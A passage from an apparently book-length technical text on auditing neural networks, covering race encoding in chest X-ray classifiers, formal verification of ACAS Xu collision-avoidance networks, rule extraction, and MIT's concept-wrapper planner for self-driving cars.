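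Studies of heart scans give mixed results on whether networks can predict race. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a study of heart MRI, reports very high accuracy. Accuracy stayed high after the researchers removed the heart from the images and fell when they cropped tightly around it. The network responded most to fat under the skin and to image artefacts. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound, could not reproduce accurate race prediction. Its networks' predictions transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on known confounders. The 2022 result is robust for chest X-rays but does not extend to every kind of scan.

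### Why decoding race does not show that a diagnosis uses it

An overseer who wants to enforce the rule needs to ask separately whether race can be read from the network's activations, whether the diagnosis depends on race, and whether errors differ between racial groups. Any one of these can be true of a network when the other two are false.

Researchers use a probe to test whether race can be predicted from a network's activations. They take a network trained to detect disease, freeze its weights, replace its last layer with a new one and train only that layer to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues applied this test to a disease-detection network, found that the new layer could predict race, and concluded that such networks risk using race in their decisions.

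An invented example shows what the probe misses. Two networks, A and B, detect fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and have the same two neurons before the last layer. Each reports an effusion if its score exceeds 2.5.

| Patient | Group | Effusion? | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score A (n1 + n2) | Score B (1.5·n1 + 0.5·n2) | Probe (n1 − n2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | yes | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
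| 2 | Y | yes | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | X | no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Y | no | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

The probe identifies the group perfectly in both networks. Network A gives the same score to patients with the same condition, whatever their group. Network B gives group X higher scores and wrongly classifies patient 3 as having an effusion. The difference comes entirely from the weights of the last layer, which the probe replaces.

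Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that this problem occurs in practice. They ran the same probe on CheXpert images with four versions of one network design.

| What the network had learned before the probe | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black | AUC, White |
|---|---|---|---|
| diagnosis, from all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
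| diagnosis, from White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| nothing (random weights) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The ImageNet network had never processed an X-ray, so it can't have learned to use race in diagnosis, yet the probe gave the same result for it as for the diagnostic networks. A positive result therefore shows only that the activations retain information about race from the image, and much of that information remains even when the weights are random. A negative result would be more informative. The diagnosis is also a weighted sum of these activations, so if no weighted sum could separate the groups, the diagnosis couldn't either. But none of the networks in the table gave a negative result, so a rule requiring one would probably reject every usable X-ray classifier.

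Glocker and colleagues also looked at the main directions in which the activations varied between patients. In the diagnostic network, patients with and without disease separated clearly along one direction, but the racial groups showed no obvious pattern. Statistical tests found some association between race and the outputs, including the effusion score for Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, and warned that their method could miss weak links.

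### Removing race, or changing it in the picture

A more direct test of dependence is to remove the group information and see whether the diagnosis changes. In the invented example, group X averages (2.5, 0.5) on the two neurons and group Y averages (0.5, 2.5). Subtracting each group's average leaves (0.5, 0.5) for both ill patients and (−0.5, −0.5) for both healthy ones. The probe can no longer separate the groups, but the activations still separate ill patients from healthy ones.

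In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed each of 24 patient characteristics from the models' activations on 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images. After each removal, they trained a new classifier on the remaining activations and measured how far its AUC fell across ten findings. Probes could distinguish Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing race lowered the new classifier's AUC by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to decode, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the new classifier's AUC by 0.018, about twelve times as much.

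This is good evidence that a classifier can work without the race signal, but weaker evidence that any given classifier doesn't use it. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so it could have learned to use other information even if the original had relied on race. Their method also removes only what a weighted sum of the activations can detect, and a small neural network could still predict race from the cleaned activations with an AUC of 0.91. When they repeated the test with a method that removes more complex patterns, race and sex still mattered least of the five characteristics they tested.

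The other approach is to edit the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they cut out the caption, and it works well when the cue is known. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), researchers trained effusion classifiers on data in which the X-ray view predicted disease to varying degrees. They then used an image generator to recreate each X-ray from the other view and counted how often the classifier changed its answer. This exposed shortcuts that ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal.

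*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) applies the idea to race by generating X-rays with the patient's race altered. The result is harder to interpret because, although a radiologist can confirm that a generated image shows the other view, nobody can tell by looking at an X-ray whether race, and only race, has changed. If the diagnosis changes, the generator may have altered something else, such as the apparent size of the heart. If it doesn't, the generator may have missed the cue that the classifier uses.

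### Different errors for different groups

Comparing error rates requires only the network's outputs and a record of each patient's race, not access to the network itself. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that X-ray classifiers wrongly labelled under-served patients as healthy more often than other patients.

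Glocker and colleagues examined how much of this comes from the patients in the test data. In MIMIC-CXR, their network wrongly reported "no finding" for 25% of Black patients with a finding and 19% of White patients with one. When they resampled the test patients so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease, the rates were 21% and 20%. A gap remained for pleural effusion in CheXpert, where the network caught 78% of effusions in White patients and 72% in Black patients even after resampling. The gaps also stayed about the same when they tested a network trained at the other hospital, which suggests that they come from the patients or their labels rather than from something one network had learned.

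Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found that most of the difference between groups appears when a threshold turns a model's score into a yes or no. They tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. The AUC did not differ significantly between racial groups in any model, so the models ranked patients about equally well within each group. But when everyone shared the same threshold, the false-alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, they differed significantly in 54 models, by a median of 6. If one group's scores are all slightly higher, a shared threshold catches more of its ill patients and raises more false alarms.

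The obvious fix for unequal error rates is to set a separate threshold for each racial group, but then the system uses race openly. Lotter's study, as Lotfinia and colleagues describe it, reduced a gap in missed diagnoses by setting a separate threshold for each radiograph view, which doesn't require the patient's race. A network could also use race and still have equal error rates, if using it happened to cancel out a difference in the data. Equal error rates and not using race are therefore separate requirements that sometimes conflict.

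### Does removing race help at another hospital?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, using six training methods, some of which penalise a network for encoding race, sex or age. Models that encoded these characteristics more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. For effusion, the correlation between how strongly models encoded race and the size of the gap between racial groups was 0.71. Comparing models that encode a characteristic to different degrees gives better evidence that they use it than probing a single model does, but a training setting could affect both the encoding and the gap. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* builds a formal test on the same comparison.

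Kim and colleagues found no such link between dependence on race and the gap between groups, but they measured the gap differently. They compared the best and worst AUC among four racial groups, while Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold. The AUC gap averaged 0.069, and removing race barely changed it. Small groups give noisy estimates, so this gap is above zero even when a model serves all groups equally. Lotfinia and colleagues found no statistically significant AUC differences within hospitals, so much of the 0.069 may be noise, which removing race could not reduce.

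In the Boston data, methods that discourage models from encoding demographic information closed the gaps between groups with little loss of AUC. But in some cases they worsened other measures, including calibration, the match between a predicted risk and how often patients with that risk are ill. Models that were fairer in Boston weren't reliably fairer at other hospitals, and in 5 of 16 combinations of disease and demographic characteristic they tended to be less fair there. Choosing the models that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the models with the smallest gap in Boston. For race, the evidence from other hospitals comes from a single dataset, CheXpert, because the other four didn't record it.

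A simpler method is to remove part of the image. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs, trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert. A probe's AUC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the diagnostic AUC hardly changed (0.742 and 0.738). Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered the probe's AUC further, to 0.566, but also reduced the diagnostic AUC to 0.696. On the MIMIC-CXR images, neither method changed the probe's AUC much.

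### What a hospital can certify

A hospital can't certify that an X-ray classifier does not use race, because it would have to show that no cue linked to race affects any diagnosis, and nobody has a full list of those cues. The pneumonia team could check how a logistic regression treated asthma by reading one weight, but the X-ray network has no single weight for race. The rule is also unclear about proxies. A network may raise its estimate for front-to-back X-rays because those patients are sicker. If that view is more common in one racial group, the hospital has to decide whether this counts as using race.

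A hospital can certify narrower statements about its classifier. It can report the share of edited images in which changing a named cue, such as the X-ray view, changes the diagnosis. It can also report how much accuracy the classifier loses when a specified method removes race from its activations, provided it tests the classifier it actually runs. Finally, it can report the error rates for each racial group among its own patients at the threshold it uses, which come closest to describing what patients experience. Calculating these rates requires recording race, so a hospital that deletes the field to obey the rule loses its best means of checking for harm.

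Even a test that compares false-alarm rates between groups can miss a gap if it includes too few patients. Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on X-rays that don't show the finding, from 200 Black and 2,000 White patients, and the false-alarm rate is around 20% in both groups. The margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus six percentage points, as large as the median gap at the second hospital Lotfinia and colleagues studied. Yang and colleagues also recommend continuous monitoring of each group's results, because a change in patients or equipment can open a gap in a model that was fair when the hospital tested it.

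## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving that a network obeys a rule

For some networks and some rules, it is possible to prove that the network obeys the rule, though a hospital can't prove that an X-ray classifier never uses race. A well-known example is ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises a drone when to turn away from another aircraft. Its networks take in five numbers, such as a distance and a speed, so people can state exactly which situations a rule covers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten such rules on prototype networks in *Reluplex*. They used a form of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a network satisfies a precise condition for every input in a given set.

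The designers of ACAS Xu first worked out the best advisory for a huge number of situations and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. The table's size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained neural networks to imitate it. The prototype has 45 networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights.

A separate network handles each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of the five options, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advisory. "Clear of conflict" lets the drone keep its course. The other four are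 weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) or strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But however many encounters engineers simulate, a network could still fail in one they didn't simulate.

### A rule written as ranges

Under one of the ten rules, the advisory must not be "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone. Katz and colleagues wrote it as follows.

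| Quantity | Condition |
|---|---|
| distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| direction to the intruder | within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead |
| intruder's heading relative to the drone's | at least 3.10 radians, so nearly opposite |
| drone's speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |
| required output | the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five |

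The rule was applied to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three are for drones with no current turn advisory and at least 60 seconds before vertical separation is lost, when staying on course may well be right.

The ranges cover far fewer situations than the sentence describes. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second. Even a strong turn changes the drone's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. A proof of this rule therefore excludes a gross fault in the network, but it doesn't show that the warning comes early enough, and it doesn't cover an intruder 2,000 feet away.

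### Searching for an input that breaks the rule

A verifier, the program that does the proving, searches for an input that lies within the ranges and gives a forbidden output. If it finds one, anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network once. If it shows that no such input exists, the rule holds for every input in the ranges, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

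The step that takes the least computation is to bound each neuron's activation. For example, the three-pixel network has one neuron, h = max(0, −x1 + 2·x2 − x3), and outputs "bright bar" if h exceeds 0.5. A rule might require that output whenever x1 and x3 are between 0 and 0.2 and x2 is between 0.8 and 1. Within those ranges, h is lowest when the outer pixels are as bright as allowed and the middle one is as dark as allowed, which gives −0.2 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.2. It is highest, 2.0, when the outer pixels are black and the middle one is white. The network obeys the rule because h is always above 0.5.

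Bounds get looser in a network with more layers. In the version with neurons a, b and c, the output is "bright bar" if 0.9·a + 1.4·b − 1.6·c exceeds 0.5. Let the outer pixels range from 0 to 0.3 and the middle one from 0.7 to 1.

| Neuron | Weighted sum, before negative values become zero | State |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.58 to 1.51 | always on |
| b | 0.15 to 0.75 | always on |
| c | −0.40 to 0.32 | on or off |

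Combining the worst values gives a score of 0.9 × 0.58 + 1.4 × 0.15 − 1.6 × 0.32 = 0.22. This is below 0.5, so the bounds don't prove the rule. But no picture has this score, because a is lowest when the left pixel is black and b is lowest when the left pixel is at 0.3.

The verifier can now consider two cases for neuron c. If c is on, the score simplifies to −2.55·x1 + 2.65·x2 − 1.57·x3, and its lowest value in the ranges is 0.62. If c is off, the score is −0.63·x1 + 2.01·x2 − 0.29·x3, and its lowest value is 1.13. Both are above 0.5, so the rule holds. The rule fails with wider ranges of 0 to 0.4 for the outer pixels and 0.6 to 1 for the middle one. The picture (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) scores −0.06 and is classified as "no bar", although its middle pixel is the brightest.

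Two cases were enough here because the bounds had already settled a and b. Otherwise there would have been eight. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there could be as many as 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

Reluplex puts off splitting for as long as possible. It builds on the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It treats each neuron's weighted sum and output as separate numbers that may temporarily be inconsistent, then corrects the inconsistencies one by one. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose output always equals its input, and ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. The program starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. One neuron must then output 0.5, so the program raises its sum to 0.5, which requires an input of 0.5. All the values are now consistent, so the program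 has shown that such an input exists without any splitting.

On the ACAS Xu networks, the program split a neuron only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues often found that after it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds settled the rest.

### Why no method is fast on every network

They also proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In these puzzles, each clause lists three statements, and the solver must choose which statements are true so that every clause contains at least one true statement. For each clause, a small piece of network computes

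y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

where each q is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The result is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results, so for a puzzle with 50 clauses, asking whether the output can reach 50 is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Particular networks can still be easy, and the ACAS Xu networks turned out to be manageable.

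### What the search found

| Rule, in words | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours for the proofs |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 7.8 hours |
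| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 3.5 hours |
| Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proof | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |
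| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proof | 28 hours |
| Distant intruder after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof | 5.5 hours |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 ended in a counterexample and 5 ran out of time. Reluplex answered each of eight simpler questions in at most 93 seconds, while none of five general-purpose solvers answered more than three of them within four hours.

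The counterexample to the "weak left" rule exposed a real fault in the network. The rule covers encounters in which the intruder is behind the drone and to its right, flying in nearly the same direction, with 100 seconds left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. In at least one such encounter, the network recommended neither of the permitted options and disagreed with the table it was meant to imitate. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

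The 35 counterexamples to the "never the worst option" rule arose because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. A drone that is already turning may be advised to keep turning even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault lay in the rule. Verification can therefore also reveal mistakes in the rules people write.

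Reluplex rounded its numbers, as ordinary programs do, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the proofs but don't guarantee that they are correct.

### Verification tools in 2026

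Verification has become much faster since 2017. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools run on hardware of equal cost. The ACAS Xu benchmark now applies the first four rules to all 45 networks and has 186 questions. Three tools answered all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per question, including the five that Reluplex had failed to answer. α,β-CROWN won the main track, answering 3,164 of 3,373 questions with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108, was built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

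| Benchmark | Weights per network | Questions | Answered by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 62 |
| vision transformers, small pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 200 (next best 123) |
| traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 36, all counterexamples |
| residual networks, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
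| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG16 questions allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons settled. Some of the other benchmarks exclude questions that were easy to prove, so these scores don't measure how often a tool would succeed on a typical picture.

The best tools now bound each neuron with linear formulas in the inputs instead of single numbers, and compute many bounds at once on graphics chips. Some recent work still builds directly on *Reluplex*, such as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which applies its approach to convolutional networks, the kind whose detectors scan the whole picture. In the toy example, while neuron c's sum stays between −0.40 and 0.32, its output is never more than 4/9 × (sum + 0.4). Replacing c's output with this limit shows that the score is at least about −1.48·x1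 + 2.29·x2 − 0.86·x3 − 0.28, whose lowest value in the input ranges is 0.62. This proves the rule without splitting c, because the formula accounts for each pixel's effect on all three neurons together.

A tool's answer of "proved" can be wrong, because the tool is itself a complicated program. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but if no tool finds one, they count "proved" as correct. This matters for the vision transformer benchmark, because the tool with a perfect score there had wrong results on other benchmarks. Most pictures with counterexamples had been removed from that benchmark, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably have scored close to 100%. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs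 that another program can check.

The competition's new file format can also express rules that compare two runs of the same network. One example is "a history of asthma must never lower a patient's predicted risk", which compares a patient with asthma to the same patient without it. The 1997 pneumonia network had only eight neurons in its middle layer, so today's tools could probably determine whether it obeys this rule for every possible patient.

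### From a proved network to an approved aircraft

The equipment maker Collins Aerospace supplied the maintenance benchmark, in which a network predicts how long an aircraft part will last. Its description for the competition says that machine-learning products for safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance design and verification methods to win approval from the authorities. In 2023 Collins and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, published a joint technical report on using formal methods for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that a trained model meets its requirements. The report shows that a regulator is interested in such proofs, but it is not a rule that accepts them in place of testing.

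A network that obeys all its rules could still steer a drone into a collision, because each rule concerns one advisory at one moment. A proof that rules out collisions has to follow the drone and the intruder over time, since each advisory changes the positions that determine the next one. Sasaki et al. (2026) describe a separate competition for such closed-loop problems, in which a network controls a moving system. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an earlier analysis of the ACAS X table that identified situations in which collisions cannot occur. The combined proof would still assume that the sensors measure distance and speed correctly.

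### "Pedestrian" has no range of pixels

People could write rules for ACAS Xu because each input has a meaning of its own, unlike a single pixel. To write "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake" as ranges, someone would have to specify the brightness values that make up a pedestrian in every pose, coat, distance and light. That specification could itself be used to detect pedestrians, so there would be little need to train a network.

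Most proofs for image classifiers therefore cover a substitute rule, that the class of a given photograph must stay the same when every pixel value may change by up to a small amount. In the vision transformer benchmark, the limit is 1/255, one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. Each picture has 3,072 values, so even if each value can only stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10^1466 altered pictures, too many to test one by one. A proof covers them all, but to a person they all look like the original. If the pedestrian moves one pixel to the left, values along the edge of a dark coat might jump from 0.2 to 0.8, and the proof no longer applies.

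Katz and colleagues ran this type of check on an ACAS Xu network at five inputs. The running time rose steeply with the size of the permitted change. For one input, the check took 6 seconds for a change of 0.01 and four hours for a change of 0.1.

In the benchmark, networks trained specifically to be provable were less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, one such network was right 83.5% of the time, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network. For 66.0% of the pictures, a verifier proved that the answer was right and that no change of up to 2/255 could alter it. With a limit of 8/255, the same design's accuracy fell to 57.2%, and the share of pictures with a proof fell to 35.5%. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each picture. Even a proof for every picture in a test set would not cover new pictures.

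Other benchmarks describe changes to a scene instead of changes to pixels. One covers small movements of a camera, and the best tools answered 99 of its 100 questions, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another approach places an image generator in front of the network. In a benchmark for aircraft taxiing, the network under test steers from a camera picture, and the generator produces that picture from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values for changes in the surroundings. A rule can then cover a range of positions and headings, and nine tools answered all 60 questions. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to a snow-covered taxiway if the generator never produces one.

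### Rules taken from the neurons

If nobody can write the condition of a rule in pixels, a program might be able to find one inside the network. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that does this in four steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activations in one layer, usually near the output.
2. Train a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, to predict the network's answer from those activations.
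3. Turn each path through the tree that leads to a single answer into a rule, such as "if these neurons are on and those are off, the answer is 2".
4. Test the rule on new data, then try to prove it with a verifier.

In an example with handwritten digits, one rule for the digit 2 specifies which of 15 neurons are on and which are off. All 917 training images that fit this pattern were 2s that the network recognised, as were 94.7% of the new images that fit it. The pattern covered only 18% of the new 2s that the network recognised. A rule for the digit 5, which uses thresholds instead of on and off states, had no exceptions among the new images and covered 78% of the recognised 5s.

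The tool starts with ranges that include every training image that fits the pattern, and tries to prove the rule by searching those ranges for an input that the network would assign to some other digit. Because exceptions exist, the proof may fail. The tool then narrows the rule by fixing the layer's activations at the values from one example. If that fails too, it also fixes the pixels, and the proof is then certain to succeed because it covers a single image. An overseer who is told that a rule has been "proved" needs to know which version the verifier proved. A partial result can still be useful, for example if it shows that the network can't confuse a 2 with a 7 anywhere in the original ranges.

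Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied how hard it is in general to check rules extracted from a network. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, although users of Gopinath and colleagues' earlier prototype could already do so by running a solver separately. Wurm considers rules that have a condition on the input and a conclusion about the output, such as "if x1 is between 1 and 2, the output is at least 1". Checking whether a network obeys them is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample refutes a rule, but there is no known way to give every true rule a short proof. Katz and colleagues faced the same difficulty with rules written by people, so taking the rules from the network doesn't make them easier to check in the worst case.

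Wurm also asked whether a list of rules could replace the network. For the usual types of rule, a finite list fixes the output for every input only if the network always gives the same output. The proof uses a small region in which the output varies and each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. It rearranges the outputs there, giving each input an output that some other input in the region already had. This changes the function the network computes, but every rule still holds because the rules only limit which outputs are allowed.

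This result is less of a problem for classifiers, because it concerns exact numerical outputs and an overseer may only need to know which class wins. Each class occupies a finite number of flat-sided regions of the input space, so a finite list can determine the winning class, although the list may be far too long to read. The theorem also doesn't apply to the full list of linear formulas for a small network, because each formula calculates the output from the input instead of just limiting the output's range.

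The person who relies on an extracted rule also has to understand it. A condition such as "neuron 12 is off and neuron 29 is on" is precise enough to use in a proof, but an overseer can't tell from it whether the rule is acceptable. With a concept layer, whose units are trained to represent named human concepts, a verifier could prove a rule such as "if the pedestrian unit is on, the output is 'brake'". The proof would not show that the unit comes on whenever there is a pedestrian in the picture, which is again a rule that nobody can write in pixels.

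## A self-driving test car that reported concepts to its driver

Engineers can add a concept layer to a working network, train its units to stand for named human concepts, and make the decision pass through them. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional did this with the network that plans a car's path, and showed the concept readings to the driver during road tests. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, call the design a concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net. They posted a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature* published the paper on 2 September 2026.

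### A new last layer for the planner

A separate perception module turns the sensor data into a list of objects, which the planner combines with a map and the route. The planner generates candidate trajectories (paths the car could follow) and computes a set of activations for each. Its last layer turns each set into a score, and the car follows the highest-scoring trajectory. The team trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving to give higher scores to trajectories closer to a human driver's.

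Kenny and colleagues replaced the last layer with two new ones. The first, the concept layer, outputs a probability for each of several types of scene, such as "close to another vehicle", "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second, the scoring layer, computes the score from these probabilities alone. The team froze the rest of the network, then trained the concept layer to match the labels on recorded scenes and the scoring layer to choose the same trajectories as the original planner.

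Here is an invented example with two concepts and a score of 2 × "approaching stopped vehicle" − "close to another vehicle".

| Candidate trajectory | "Close to another vehicle" | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep speed | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| slow down | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| stop | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The car stops, and the driver's screen shows the probabilities for the chosen trajectory, 40% and 70%.

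In simulations on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, every driving measure changed by less than 1% when the new layers replaced the old one. The concept predictions were often wrong, averaging 54% accuracy, 23% precision and 77% recall on held-out data. If a concept with these averages applied to 100 scenes, the layer would detect it in 77 of them and report it in about 258 scenes where the label was absent.

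The concept figures come from the preprint. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, which describes the published version, reports that the researchers trained the layer on 130 million labelled examples so that it could identify concepts accurately. But The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published supplementary results still show classification errors. The driving figure has not changed since the preprint, where it compares CW-Net with the planner it was built on, but Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, describes it as a comparison with top driving algorithms.

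### Three unexplained stops

The road tests took place on a closed course or a private lot. An experienced safety driver switched on self-driving at the start of each test and took over if the car drove unsafely. An engineer and a researcher rode along. The screen showed the detected objects on a map, the planned trajectory and the concept percentages.

In one place the car repeatedly stopped just before a pedestrian pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone was the reason. The screen showed a high reading for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver manually moved the car away from them, the reading fell and the car drove on by itself. This supports the explanation that the car was stopping because of the parked cars, but moving it also changed its path and its position relative to everything else. According to a footnote in the preprint,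 this test used a variant of the CW-Net architecture, so the result may not fully apply to the main design.

At another spot the car always stopped next to a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with almost the same readings, so the cone was not the cause. After the team aligned the two runs in time, the distance between the concept curves was 1.12 and between the speed curves 1.6, while randomly chosen events differed by more than 200 on average. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner was hallucinating a stopped vehicle. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the cone, because it rests on the unit's label, and nobody identified what in the scene raised the reading. The team acknowledges that CW-Net can show that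 a scene resembles its training scenes of this type, but not why.

The last test involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but the concept "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%, and the driver gradually became more cautious, switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no input for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit the rider. The car stopped only because separate rule-based safeguards overruled the planner.

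A reading below 1% could also have meant that the planner was reacting to the cyclist and the concept layer had missed it. With an average recall of 77%, misses are common. The driver couldn't tell from the screen which was true, but slowing down was sensible in both cases. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data might have contained too few cyclists. More data would probably not have helped much, because the team had frozen the earlier layers, which received no information about cyclists to pass on.

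The cyclist test is the best argument for the method, because the planner would have looked safe to anyone watching from outside and the low reading was the driver's only warning. But the test also contradicts Tomov's general description of CW-Net, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it", since a safeguard outside the network applied the brakes.

### Whether the readings improved people's understanding

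The road tests had one driver and no comparison group, so Kenny and colleagues simulated the three situations online for 120 people. One group saw the concept explanations, and a control group saw generic ones that took a similar effort to read. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken view. Average agreement was 3.37 with the concept explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations.

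This effect is large, but it is a poor measure of understanding. Someone who reads "close to another vehicle" has a rival explanation for the stop and will naturally agree less with the theory about the pick-up zone. A false explanation might have lowered the ratings just as much. Also, in all three situations the driver was wrong and the screen suggested a better explanation. With a precision of 23%, there should be many situations where the driver is right and the screen suggests a wrong explanation, but the study didn't include any.

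The studies in the published version are closer to what a driver needs, because they asked people to predict the car's behaviour. According to The Rundown, one had nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. Another analysed 99 participants and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. Explanations improved predictions, including during surprising events. The larger study's public-road recordings came from a car driven by a person, so they did not show the planner controlling a car. The project's web page, cited by The Rundown, calls CW-Net a proof of concept for one type of planner and reports that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. Nobody has shown that the readings prevent crashes.

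### Dependence on a unit is not the same as meaning

In the main design the score is computed only from the concept probabilities, so the planner's choice depends on them. Kenny and colleagues therefore call the explanations causally faithful, and Kenny told MIT News that this provides "certain guarantees around the explanations". But the design doesn't guarantee that the unit labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" represents approaching a stopped vehicle, because the network has to learn that and can learn it badly.

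The scoring step gives a reason to doubt the labels. Kenny and colleagues labelled types of scene, and every candidate trajectory in a scene shares that scene's type. If the units carried only what the labels describe, the three rows of the invented table would be identical and score equally, and the planner could not choose. The units must therefore also carry information about the trajectory. A high value could plausibly mean "this path is typical of scenes where a car approaches a stopped vehicle". A path that slows to a halt would fit that description on an empty road too, so the peak beside the cone may partly reflect the plan to stop and is not enough to show that the network hallucinated a vehicle.

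A direct test would set this unit to zero just before the car brakes and check whether the planner then keeps the car moving. The road tests changed the cone or the car's position instead.

### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

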